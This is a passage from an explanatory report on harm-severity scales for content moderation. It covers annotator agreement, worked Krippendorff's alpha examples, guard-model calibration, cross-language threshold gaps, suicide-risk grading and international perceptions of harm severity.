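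A text's overall score is the highest score it receives in any of six categories of risky advice. Doshi doesn't add the scores together because the scale is ordinal, meaning it ranks severity without assuming that the steps between levels are equal. However, the framework averages the grades from its three AI judges, which does treat those steps as equal.

Some scales with similar names measure something other than severity. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) rates an image "mild" if a viewer has to interpret it to see the harm, and "moderate" if the harm is clearly present. A subtle image that reinforces a vicious stereotype would therefore rank below an obvious image of a trivial one. The lower part of that scale is closer to harm probability than to severity.

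*The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), which covers song lyrics, records severity separately from whether the harmful meaning is explicit or implied. Its severity levels run from a single swear word, through sustained objectification or general threats, to incitement or violence against named targets.

### Applying a rubric or giving an opinion

A clear rubric determines the labels only if annotators follow it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking people to label text. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply written rules even if they disagree with them, while in descriptive annotation they give their own view.

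Suppose an annotator is labeling the text "Pensioners shouldn't be allowed to drive." If the rubric lists prejudiced opinions under low severity, the annotator would label it low. Annotators asked for their own views might disagree, with some 25-year-olds calling it safe and some 75-year-olds calling it medium. Their answers would show how people feel about the remark, but a provider that took a majority vote would lose the disagreement and still lack a consistent rule.

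Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by asking three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave personal opinions, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition to go by. Average agreement was 93.7% with the detailed guidelines, 73.9% for personal opinions and 72.5% with the short definition.

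In the experiment, telling people to apply a definition made no difference when the definition was short, and they apparently fell back on their own views. Annotators given only a sentence or two on each severity level would probably do the same. But the experiment used a yes-or-no question, so it doesn't show how well detailed guidelines would work with four levels.

Applying a rubric suits moderation better because a provider wants the classifier to follow one policy, and customers can read that policy and object to it. But agreement among annotators doesn't make the policy right. If the rubric's definition of medium severity includes neutral references to genocide, careful annotators will all label them medium.

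Opinions are more useful for deciding what the rubric should contain. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people everywhere saw support for mass murder as very harmful but differed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language is. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that companies' own risk assessments tend to overlook the people who get hurt. Their framework ranks harms in reported AI incidents using severity judgements from people outside the company, including affected users. A provider could consult such people about its rubric and still require annotators to apply the final version.

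Annotators usually don't record which guideline led them to a label, according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), which proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label. Without that record, a medium label for violence doesn't show whether the annotator saw a historical reference or a set of instructions. If a provider trained its classifier on such records, the classifier could return a reason along with the level, and the textbook publisher could allow one kind of medium content while blocking the other.

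### Who assigns the levels

The research teams behind these scales disclose a fair amount about who or what did the labelling.

| Scale | Who or what assigned the levels |
|---|---|
| BingoGuard, training data | The generator that wrote each text |
| BingoGuard, test data | Human experts |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 28 paid annotators working with AI |
| LionGuard 2 | Three language models |
| MME-Safety | GPT-4o |
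| Doshi's medical scale | Three language models |
| Microsoft | Not stated in its rubric or *Transparency Note* |

Ji and colleagues report that their annotators worked full time for about $8 to $9 an hour, against a minimum wage of $3.69 in Beijing, and that a university ethics board approved the work. Yin and colleagues describe their annotators inconsistently. The main text describes six independent annotators who graded 200 test items to check agreement, but the appendix describes five of the paper's own authors. People who helped develop a rubric may find it clearer than strangers would.

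Language models now do much of the labelling. Ding and colleagues used one to propose severity labels for their test set, and trained annotators then reviewed the labels. Tan and colleagues compared six language models with six people and used the three models that best matched the people to label everything. They kept a text only if all three models agreed, because this produced a more accurate classifier. But the filter also removed many borderline texts, which a deployer's choice of threshold affects most. Doshi's medical grades came from language models alone, and the comparison with clinicians was still under way when the paper appeared.

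Microsoft publishes the levels, sample sentences and the eight languages in which it trained and tested its text classifier. Neither the rubric nor the *Transparency Note* states who labelled the training data, how many people labelled each item, or whether they applied the published rubric or gave their own opinions. A company might keep detailed labelling instructions private to stop people using them to evade the filter, but that wouldn't explain omitting the number of annotators or the countries they came from.

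The *Transparency Note* gives no accuracy figures, on the grounds that accuracy depends on the customer's use and data. Microsoft advises customers to run their own tests and suggests starting with 50 texts or images per category. If a customer spread 50 texts evenly over the four levels, each level would have 12 or 13, and one wrong grade would change the accuracy estimate for that level by about eight percentage points.

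## How far annotators agree on severity

Annotators who apply the same rubric to the same message often choose different severity levels. In a study from November 2026, all five annotators chose the same severity for only about one in 25 bullying comments. When annotators disagree, a classifier trained on their labels has no agreed label to learn from. If a deployer blocks at medium, the messages it blocks then depend on whose labels the provider kept.

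### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of messages that two annotators label alike, but annotators can agree by luck. If two annotators each label 90% of messages safe and 10% harmful at random, they will still agree on about 82% of them.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

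α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average gap between the labels that different annotators gave the same message. Expected disagreement is the average gap between two labels drawn at random from all the labels, whichever messages they came from. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agreed no more than expected by chance. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.8 and treat results between about 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative.

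On a severity scale, two annotators disagree more when one labels a message low and the other high than when one labels it low and the other medium. The ordinal version of alpha accounts for this by squaring the gaps between labels, so a two-step gap can count four times as much as a one-step gap. In this invented example, two pairs of annotators each label six messages.

| Message | Ana and Ben | Squared gap | Cleo and Dan | Squared gap |
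|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, low | 0 | low, low | 0 |
| 2 | low, medium | 1 | low, high | 4 |
| 3 | medium, low | 1 | high, low | 4 |
| 4 | medium, medium | 0 | medium, medium | 0 |
| 5 | high, high | 0 | medium, medium | 0 |
| 6 | high, high | 0 | high, high | 0 |
| Average | | 0.33 | | 1.33 |

The averages are the observed disagreement. The expected disagreement is the average squared gap between two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from a pair's 12 labels. Each pair used every level four times, so if the first label is low, the remaining 11 are three lows, four mediums and four highs, and the average squared gap is (3 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 11 = 20/11. It is also 20/11 if the first is high, and 8/11 if the first is medium. The average of the three is 16/11, or 1.45.

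Ana and Ben: α = 1 − 0.33 / 1.45 = 0.77

Cleo and Dan: α = 1 − 1.33 / 1.45 = 0.08

Both pairs agreed on four of six messages, and a version of alpha that ignores the order of the levels is 0.54 for both.

Krippendorff's ordinal formula measures the distance between two levels by counting the labels that lie between them, not by subtracting the level numbers. Renumbering the levels without changing their order therefore doesn't change the result, as Stevens required for ordinal scales. Here, the distance across two steps was exactly twice the distance across one only because the annotators used every level equally often.

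Weighted kappa is a similar measure for two annotators. It estimates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label, instead of pooling their labels. Its usual "quadratic" form squares the number of steps between two labels, so it does assume that all steps are equal. It is 0.75 for Ana and Ben and 0 for Cleo and Dan.

A deployer can't learn from either measure how often annotators disagree at its own threshold. If the threshold is medium, Ana and Ben disagree about whether to block messages 2 and 3, and so do Cleo and Dan. Once two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the size of the gap between them doesn't matter. Alpha for the decision to block or allow is 0.31 for both pairs, even though Ana and Ben's alpha on the full scale is 0.77. If the threshold is set at high, Ana and Ben agree perfectly. A provider would tell its customers more by publishing agreement for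 each threshold than by publishing one overall figure.

### Five annotators and one label

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, analysed 106,618 comments from 430 Instagram threads. Five crowd workers had labelled each comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers counted a comment as cyberbullying if at least three of the five workers did, which left 11,310. They then set aside 1,757 comments on which severity levels tied for the most votes. The next table shows how the workers voted on the remaining 9,553, grouped by the severity level with the most votes.

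| Votes | Mild | Moderate | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 2.4% | 4.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Four agree | 19.6% | 23.3% | 29.2% | 21.6% |
| Three against two | 27.4% | 31.5% | 18.5% | 28.6% |
| Three, one and one | 25.4% | 25.3% | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| No label has more than two | 25.2% | 15.1% | 12.1% | 20.4% |

All five workers agreed on 392 comments. In a fifth of cases, the winning severity level got only two of the five votes. Including the tied comments would lower the unanimous share further, to about 3.5%.

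Alpha was 0.32 for all the comments on the full four-level scale, but 0.19 for the 9,553 bullying comments on the three severity levels. The first figure is higher because about 89% of all the comments weren't cyberbullying, and the workers mostly agreed about those. In the invented example, if Cleo and Dan label six more messages and call every one safe, their alpha rises from 0.08 to 0.88, although they still disagree completely about messages 2 and 3. A provider could report high agreement on a severity scale when its annotators agree only about which messages are harmless.

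When Bisharat and colleagues put the "not cyberbullying" votes back in for the bullying comments, alpha fell to 0.09. The researchers had picked comments that most workers considered bullying, so the "not cyberbullying" votes were always in the minority.

Most disagreements were small, with 68.7% of differing label pairs only one level apart. When the majority chose mild, 96% of the dissenting labels were moderate. Disagreements between mild and moderate still matter to a deployer that blocks at moderate, because they fall exactly on its threshold.

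### What a majority label leaves out

Suppose three annotators rate a comment mild, one rates it moderate and one rates it severe. The majority label is mild, so a product that blocks at moderate lets the comment through, even though two of the five annotators rated it moderate or higher. Training data that keeps only the majority label doesn't distinguish this comment from one that all five annotators rated mild.

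The missing votes matter because deployers have different cutoffs. Suppose they treat the share of annotators who would block the comment, 0.4, as the probability of harm. The children's game from the case for deployer choice, with a cutoff of 0.05, should block the comment, and so should the office chatbot, with a cutoff of 0.33. The novelists' tool, with a cutoff of 0.67, should allow it. If they had only the label "mild", all three would treat the comment alike. A provider that takes a majority vote has in effect set its own threshold, at half the annotators, before any deployer sees a score.

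Bisharat and colleagues tested whether a classifier could predict the split among annotators instead. They measured its error by adding the squared differences between its percentages and the annotators'. For the comment above, a model that predicts 60%, 20% and 20% has an error of 0, and a model that assigns 100% to "mild" has an error of 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24.

Five people are a small sample of everyone who might have labelled a comment, so even an ideal model would sometimes miss their exact split. The researchers estimated that the lowest achievable average error was 0.069. Their baseline, a model trained on majority labels, had an average error of 0.294, and they measured how much of the gap each improvement closed.

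| Change to the model | Average error | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0% |
| Reduce its overconfidence, using one number | 0.182 | 50% |
| Adjust its output to fit the annotators' splits, using 12 numbers | 0.144 | 67% |
| Train it on the splits as well | 0.137 | 70% |

Neither adjustment changes the model itself, so a provider could add them to a classifier it already sells. The second worked almost as well when the team fitted it to a single label per comment (0.146), so a provider wouldn't need five annotators for every comment. But on two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse of chatbots, the 12-number adjustment did no better than the single number, which closed 63% of the gap on the first and 27% on the second.

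The adjusted model also couldn't identify which comments people would disagree about. Its uncertainty scored 0.54 as a detector of contested comments, where 0.50 is chance. A deployer would therefore get a more accurate picture of the doubt across all its comments, but couldn't use the model's uncertainty to find the ones that most need a second opinion. Training on annotators' disagreements didn't clearly help with severe comments either. The researchers didn't test whether moderators make better decisions when they see these disagreements.

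### How different groups use the scale

Annotators may disagree partly because people from different backgrounds use a severity scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues at Google looked for this in two public datasets whose raters scored harm from 0 to 4. They compared each group's scores with a reference that labelled every item safe or unsafe.

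The first measure, monotonic precision area, tests whether items are more likely to be unsafe, according to the reference, with each step up a group's scale. The second, weighted recall area, tests whether the group scores unsafe items higher than safe ones.

A group can do well on the second measure and badly on the first. Suppose that, according to the reference labels, 5% of the items a group scores 0 are unsafe, as are 60% of the items at each of scores 1, 2 and 3, and 95% of the items it scores 4. The group separates safe from unsafe fairly well, but its middle scores are interchangeable. If a deployer raised its blocking threshold from 2 to 3 on this group's scores, it would release the 2s, which are just as likely to be unsafe as the 3s it would still block.

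The first dataset contains AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. Raters came from five ethnic groups, two genders and three age groups, and five trained experts also labelled each image under written guidelines. The second contains 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, and the team grouped the people who rated them by age, sexuality and how important religion was to them.

| Dataset | Reference | Groups whose scores tracked it least |
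|---|---|---|
| Images | Trained experts | Latinx and East Asian raters, on the first measure |
| Images | The other crowd raters | Black raters, on both measures |
| Comments | The other crowd raters | Religious raters and LGBTQ+ raters, on the first measure |

Black raters' scores were the same in both comparisons and only the reference changed, so low agreement doesn't show that a group rates carelessly. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement did. They warn against using the measures to exclude anyone. A provider that dropped raters for disagreeing with the crowd would have dropped Black raters first. If it had used the experts as the reference, it would have started with Latinx and East Asian raters.

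However, ethnicity explains only a small part of the disagreement. When raters were compared with the expert reference, a score combining the two measures ranged across ethnic groups from 0.44 to 0.53 for sexual images and from 0.27 to 0.30 for images showing bias, so it varied more by subject than by group. Raters agreed only slightly more with members of their own ethnic group than with other people. The largest difference was for Black raters, whose agreement score was 0.26 among themselves and 0.23 with others.

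The 35 people who rated an image generated from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory" used every score from 0 to 4. Thirty of their scores would have blocked the image at a threshold of 2, and 16 at a threshold of 3.

### Training, rubrics and narrow subjects

Some studies find much better agreement. Yin and colleagues report an ordinal alpha of 0.67 for BingoGuard's severity levels. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) report that three psychiatrists who graded suicide risk in 20 posts reached a weighted kappa of about 0.94.

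A tighter rubric probably explains some of the difference. BingoGuard's annotators had a detailed rubric, while the Instagram workers had one sentence and one example per level. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports that researchers who labelled 400 tweets agreed only moderately without criteria, but that some pairs agreed almost perfectly once they applied criteria.

Röttger and colleagues found that giving annotators a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their personal opinions. This weakens one of the arguments in the Instagram study. Bisharat and colleagues reason that because their workers had a rubric with examples, the remaining disagreement must come from the subjectivity of the task and not from vague instructions. A fuller rubric might have removed a good deal of that disagreement.

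Grading how offensive a comment is tends to be harder than detecting whether it is offensive at all. The annotators for *HateBR* (2021), a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments, reached 75% agreement on whether a comment was offensive and 47% on how offensive it was.

Professional training seems to help only in some tasks. The three psychiatrists had no practice session with their rubric, so practice can't explain their agreement. Yet the board-certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. Both groups were experts working on a narrow subject. The difference may be that clinicians already use an established scale for suicide risk to decide what to do next, but have no such scale for judging a chatbot's reply.

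Annotators can also apply different thresholds on a narrow subject. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones and found stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with their 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer's agreement with each of them was barely above chance. If a provider had hired three annotators like the newcomer, its classifier would have been trained to flag stigma much more often, and the deployer could not have discovered this from the control panel settings.

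Agreement scores also depend on which items annotators grade. Clear contrasts between items raise alpha and kappa, as Cleo and Dan's six safe messages did. BingoGuard's made-to-order responses were probably easier to grade than real comments, and the psychiatrists' posts came from a collection that deliberately included extra cases from the ends of the scale. The figures 0.19, 0.67 and 0.94 therefore do not measure the same thing.

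### Values or noise

Two annotators who choose different severity levels may both be right, because a text can be ambiguous or have several reasonable labels. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "variation" rather than "disagreement" for this reason. Two careful annotators could easily choose different levels for the message about knowing which bus someone takes.

Other disagreements are mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where one annotator scored the same AI response twice. In one case, the response only repeated the user's words. The annotator correctly gave it a 1 on one occasion but a 91 on another, most likely because they hadn't read it properly. Cases where the annotator seemed torn over a real question of values were the rarest.

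A good way for a provider to tell differing views from noise is to have the same annotators rate the same message again. If one annotator says "low" both times and another says "medium" both times, they probably hold different views. If both change their answers, either the ratings are noisy or the message is one that nobody can rate consistently.

Most datasets don't allow this check. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that when only three people label a post, a split of two to one could mean one of them misread it. The Instagram data includes five votes per comment but doesn't identify who cast them.

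The disagreement in the Instagram votes seems to reflect both real differences in judgment and careless labeling. Attacks on people's gender divided the workers most and political attacks divided them least, a pattern that random clicking wouldn't produce. But when the majority called a comment severe, 27% of the dissenting labels were mild. Some of those workers may have had a much higher tolerance for abuse, and some may not have been paying attention. Demographic data would only partly help to tell them apart, because people's moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than their demographic group does, according to the research reviewed in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026).

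To the extent that annotators disagree about severity because their values differ, the disagreement supports letting deployers choose the blocking threshold. A provider that sets one threshold for everyone sides with some annotators over others who understood the message equally well. A forum for teenagers and a forum for comedians could reasonably choose different thresholds.

Changing the blocking threshold makes a product stricter or looser, but it doesn't change whose judgements the severity scale represents. In the irony dataset that Bisharat and colleagues used, men labelled 32% of items ironic and women 30%, yet the two groups' majority verdicts differed on 26% of items. Some of those differences may be chance, since the majority in a small group of raters can flip easily. Where the differences are real, no threshold could make a model trained on the men's labels match the women's,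 because the groups labelled similar numbers of items ironic but disagreed about which ones. A deployer whose community disagrees in this way with a harassment classifier's annotators would need a classifier trained on that community's labels, or one that follows a written policy.

To the extent that disagreement among annotators is noise, it undermines the cutoff equally whether the provider or the deployer sets it. Two nearly identical comments could fall on opposite sides of medium because different people labeled the training examples. Moving the threshold would only change which comments were affected.

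Annotators agreed more often about severe comments than about milder ones. At least four of the five Instagram workers agreed on 45% of the comments labelled severe, compared with 28% of those labelled moderate and 22% of those labelled mild. A floor that covers only the most severe content therefore rests on more consistent judgements than one set at medium, although fewer than four workers agreed on more than half of the severe comments.

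## Whether a score means the same thing in every harm category

Microsoft's default filters block hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at the same level, medium. A deployer that keeps this default treats medium hate and medium self-harm as about equally serious. It may also assume that the classifier is equally reliable in both categories.

People often confuse three properties of a score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often messages with that score turn out to be harmful. It is well ordered if it rises with severity within a category, so a death threat scores higher than an insult. Its levels are comparable if each is equally serious in every category, so letting through a medium-severity message does about the same damage in any of them.

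A score can have one of these properties without the others. A calibrated probability may not rise with severity, as the two game-chat messages in the first section showed. A classifier might also rank messages perfectly by severity within each category, yet rate a rude joke as medium for hate and a suicide plan as medium for self-harm.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a classifier's decisions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the label it chose. (A message with a harm probability of 0.1 counts as "safe" with a confidence of 0.9.) In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of decisions that were correct. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

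ECE = sum over all bins of (share of messages in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

This invented example has 1,000 messages in three bins.

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

ECE = (0.2 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.08) = 0.08, or 8%

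A classifier can have a low ECE across all messages but large errors in individual categories. Suppose it gives a harm probability of 0.8 to 100 messages about hate and 100 about self-harm, and that 95 of the hate messages and 65 of the self-harm messages are harmful. Overall, 160 of the 200 messages, or 80%, are harmful, so the ECE is zero. But a deployer that blocks at 0.8 will wrongly block 5 hate messages and 35 self-harm messages.

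### Overconfident guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. An ECE above 10% is usually considered poor. Several models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

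A classifier could classify prompts well and still be poorly calibrated. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9% on prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Calibration error also depended on which language model had written the response. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on those from Zephyr. A deployer that changes the language model behind its chatbot should therefore recheck its threshold, even if it keeps the same classifier.

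One cause may be that guard models judge the prompt when they should be judging the response. Liu and colleagues had three versions of Llama Guard assess a blank response, which can't harm anyone. The average probability the models assigned to "safe" was about 63% when the user's prompt was safe, but only 16% to 29% when it was unsafe.

The team tried three fixes that don't require retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, which can make it less confident without changing its choice of label. This reduced the original Llama Guard's ECE on responses from 22.7% to 19.4%. Contextual calibration measures which label the model favours when the input is blank, then corrects for that bias. It helped most models on prompts, but it raised WildGuard's ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1% and MD-Judge's ECE on responses from 11.4% to 33.3%. Batch calibration,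 which estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled messages, usually did worse than contextual calibration on prompts.

These results cover only safe-or-unsafe decisions, because the models and datasets divide harm into different categories. They don't show whether a score of 0.8 for hate is as reliable as 0.8 for violence. The study also left out commercial moderation services, because it couldn't simply treat their scores as probabilities.

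By 2026 the best models were better calibrated, but the problem remained. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models on seven datasets and found average ECEs from 8.75% to 25.77%. Only two were below 10%: Llama Guard 3 and the team's own LLaDA-Guard. Llama Guard 4, the newer version, did worse than Llama Guard 3. (The datasets differ from those in the 2024 study, so the two sets of averages aren't directly comparable.)

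LLaDA-Guard classifies a text by hiding some of its words and testing whether it restores them better when it assumes the text is safe or when it assumes the text is unsafe. It was less prone than Qwen3Guard to judging a response by its prompt. When Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share labelled unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and 42 for Qwen3Guard.

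ECE can also hide confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4 had a lower ECE than the largest Qwen3Guard model (12.7% against 13.8%), but it scored about three and a half times worse on a measure that penalises confident errors heavily. A deployer that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss those errors.

Changes to training can improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to be more robust to changes in wording, which cut the expected calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% but left it above 20%. *UniGuard* (2026) found that training for calibration helped a threshold chosen on one kind of task keep its meaning on others.

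*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes some newer guard models that write out their reasoning and then give a verdict in the last line. A deployer that receives only the verdict has no score to compare with a threshold. Na's model instead returns a harm probability in one step. It detected harmful responses slightly better than a larger reasoning model, with an average F1 score of 77.3% against 76.6%.

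### When there is no single right label

Calculating expected calibration error (ECE) requires one correct label for each comment, but annotators often disagree. Suppose three of five annotators call each of 100 comments harmful, so the majority label is "harmful" for all 100. A classifier that gives every comment a probability of 0.6 matches the share of annotators who called it harmful, but its ECE is 40% because it was right every time with only 60% confidence. A classifier that gives every comment a probability of 1 ignores the disagreement, yet its ECE is zero, the best possible score.

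This weakens the case against some of the models above, since part of their measured error may come from comments with no agreed label. Overconfidence is still an error, though, because a near-certain score is wrong for a comment that people disagree about.

A better test would compare the classifier's probability for each label with the share of annotators who chose it, as Bisharat and colleagues did with Instagram comments. *ProbGuard* (2026) also replaces yes-or-no labels with a graded target, but it derives that target from the outputs of language models, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities match human judgement.

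### The same threshold in different languages

The best evidence that one threshold can treat languages differently comes from outside moderation. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that answer multiple-choice questions and return a probability for each option. The services were given the same 1,000 voice assistant requests in 51 languages and had to identify what the user wanted done. If the top probability was at least 0.9, the system acted by itself, and otherwise it passed the request to a person.

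All three services favoured English, even among requests they recognised correctly in both English and another language. The English versions of these requests reached a probability of 0.9 more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points. For example, OpenAI's model correctly recognised a request for the time in three languages, with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

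This gap did not show up in ECE for OpenAI's model, which was within 1.8 points of the English figure in each language, even though the share of requests the model handled automatically was up to 32 points lower than in English. Yao and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each language to produce the same 5% error rate, but the share handled automatically was still 17 to 19 points higher in English. Translating requests into English reduced the gap to 0.8–1.4 points at the 0.9 threshold.

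*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that, in question answering, models were better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French. If harm classifiers show a similar pattern, a deployer could block a threat in English and let the same threat through in Swahili.

Direct evidence from moderation is more mixed. Tan and colleagues compared commercial services on Singlish (Singapore's mixed English) and Tamil, using a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's F1 score fell from 64.0% in Singlish to 7.4% in Tamil, and Microsoft's fell from 66.0% to 48.7%, while Google's rose from 62.5% to 73.4%. The F1 scores don't show whether OpenAI's classifier merely scored harmful Tamil messages too low, which a lower threshold could fix, or couldn't distinguish them from harmless ones.

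### Whether scores rise with severity

The BingoGuard results suggested that a well-calibrated probability can still be a poor guide to severity. A 2026 study of suicide risk shows how this could affect a deployer that needs to respond differently at each severity level.

Krishnan and colleagues collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist graded each post on a four-level scale based on an established clinical scale. Each level calls for a different response.

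| Level | What the post contains | Posts | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide, with no clear personal risk | 127 | Make resources available |
| Ideation | Passive thoughts of death or serious distress, without a plan | 54 | Engage directly, plan for safety and follow up |
| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts with signs such as considering a method | 123 | Evaluate promptly and limit access to means |
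| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis | 212 | Treat as an emergency |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns several self-harm scores between 0 and 1. The researchers took the higher of the self-harm and self-harm intent scores and divided it at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 to get four levels. They also tried a weighted mix of three scores with its own cutoffs. For comparison, they gave language models a prompt that defined each level in clinical terms. Of these models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 performed best.

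The next table shows two F1 scores for each method. One measures how well the method separates the two lower levels from the two higher ones. The other, macro F1, averages the F1 scores of the four levels, so the small Ideation group counts as much as the large Attempt group.

| Method | F1, low or high risk | Macro F1, four levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI scores, cut at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 | 0.850 | 0.377 |
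| OpenAI scores, weighted mix | 0.860 | 0.395 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the clinical prompt | 0.836 | 0.562 |

OpenAI's scores separated low risk from high risk slightly better than Claude did, but were much worse at identifying the four levels. The weighted mix put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts at the Attempt level. A platform that relied on it would have treated as emergencies at least 90 people whom the psychiatrist had graded below that level.

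Calling every post high risk would have scored 0.787, not far below OpenAI's 0.860, because 335 of the 516 posts were high risk. On a second set of 405 sentences written by a clinician, many of which didn't mention suicide, OpenAI's score for the same task fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, below the 0.50 that calling every sentence high risk would have scored.

OpenAI calibrated its scores to be probabilities, and they may still be accurate ones. Nearly every post in a suicide forum is about self-harm, so an accurate probability would be high for most posts there, whether or not the writer was in immediate danger.

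One psychiatrist graded all the study's posts and also wrote the grading rubric and the clinical prompt, which may have helped the language models match his grades. He wrote the prompt before grading, and two colleagues agreed closely with him on 20 posts, but the other 496 grades rest on his judgement alone. The posts came from one English-language forum, and the researchers sought out posts at underrepresented levels, so the results don't show how often each error would occur on an ordinary platform.

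The researchers also set the cutoffs by hand after looking at how the scores were distributed. Better cutoffs might improve OpenAI's results, but the scores for Ideation and Behavior overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them cleanly. OpenAI's classifier and Claude differ in much more than their instructions, so the gap doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the clinical prompt.

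### Comparing one kind of harm with another

Even if a classifier identified every severity level correctly, content rated medium for hate might be more harmful than content rated medium for violence. Checking this requires comparing different kinds of harm on one scale.

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of content. For half of the types, each person imagined the content appearing on Facebook and said how much they would fine the poster and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers adjusted for differences in currency and in how people used money, then averaged the two answers to get a severity value.

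In every country, severity rose faster towards the top of the ranking. The researchers fitted the curve

severity = A × e^(kx)

where x is the content's place in the ranking, counting up from the least severe. For the United States, k was 0.029, so moving up ten places raised severity by about a third. American participants gave images of child exploitation a value almost 15 times that of clickbait. When they rated how upsetting the same content was on a five-point scale, the difference was less than twofold (4.68 against 2.48). A scale with only a few levels can therefore hide very large differences in how bad people think things are.

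The money values are an imperfect measure of harm because a fine also reflects blame. Someone might impose a large fine for a hateful post and none for a desperate post about self-harm, even if both could seriously harm readers.

The next table shows the median rank of the content in each of three groups, by country, where 1 is the most severe of the 66 types.

| Country | Self-harm | Violence | Sexual content |
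|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 31 | 27 | 39.5 |
| Egypt | 31.5 | 43 | 21.5 |
| India | 36.5 | 43 | 30.5 |
| Indonesia | 23.5 | 42 | 37.5 |
| Philippines | 33 | 46 | 32 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 41 | 37.5 |
| United States | 30 | 23 | 32 |
| Vietnam | 40.5 | 40 | 43.5 |

People in Brazil, the United States and Vietnam ranked violence as more severe than sexual content, while those in the other five countries ranked sexual content as more severe. A provider that based its severity levels on American opinion would therefore put the two categories in the wrong order for Egypt. For 18 of the 66 types of content, the highest and lowest national rankings were at least 33 places apart. Countries agreed most about the most and least severe content, so a common minimum severity level for the worst material is easier to justify than a common "medium" level.

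Jiang and colleagues had only about 100 ratings for each type of content in each country, so small differences in rank could be due to chance. Their results make it unlikely that one set of severity levels would suit every country. But they compared whole types of content, not severity levels within a category, so their results can't show whether Microsoft's medium level for hate is as severe as its medium level for self-harm.

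Interviews suggest why severity is hard to compare across harm categories. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts in fields such as moderation policy and mental health, and had them sort cards describing different harms. The researchers identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity, including intent, scale, urgency and the vulnerability of the person harmed. A classifier usually can't determine from the text alone how vulnerable the reader is or how many people will see it.

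BingoGuard comes closer than most systems to a common scale, because Yin and colleagues built the rubric for every topic from the same seven dimensions. But responses with the same score in different topics may still not be equally harmful. Instructions for finding someone's home address can be as detailed as instructions for making a bomb, but the bomb could kill many more people.

### Whether one "medium" setting can be justified

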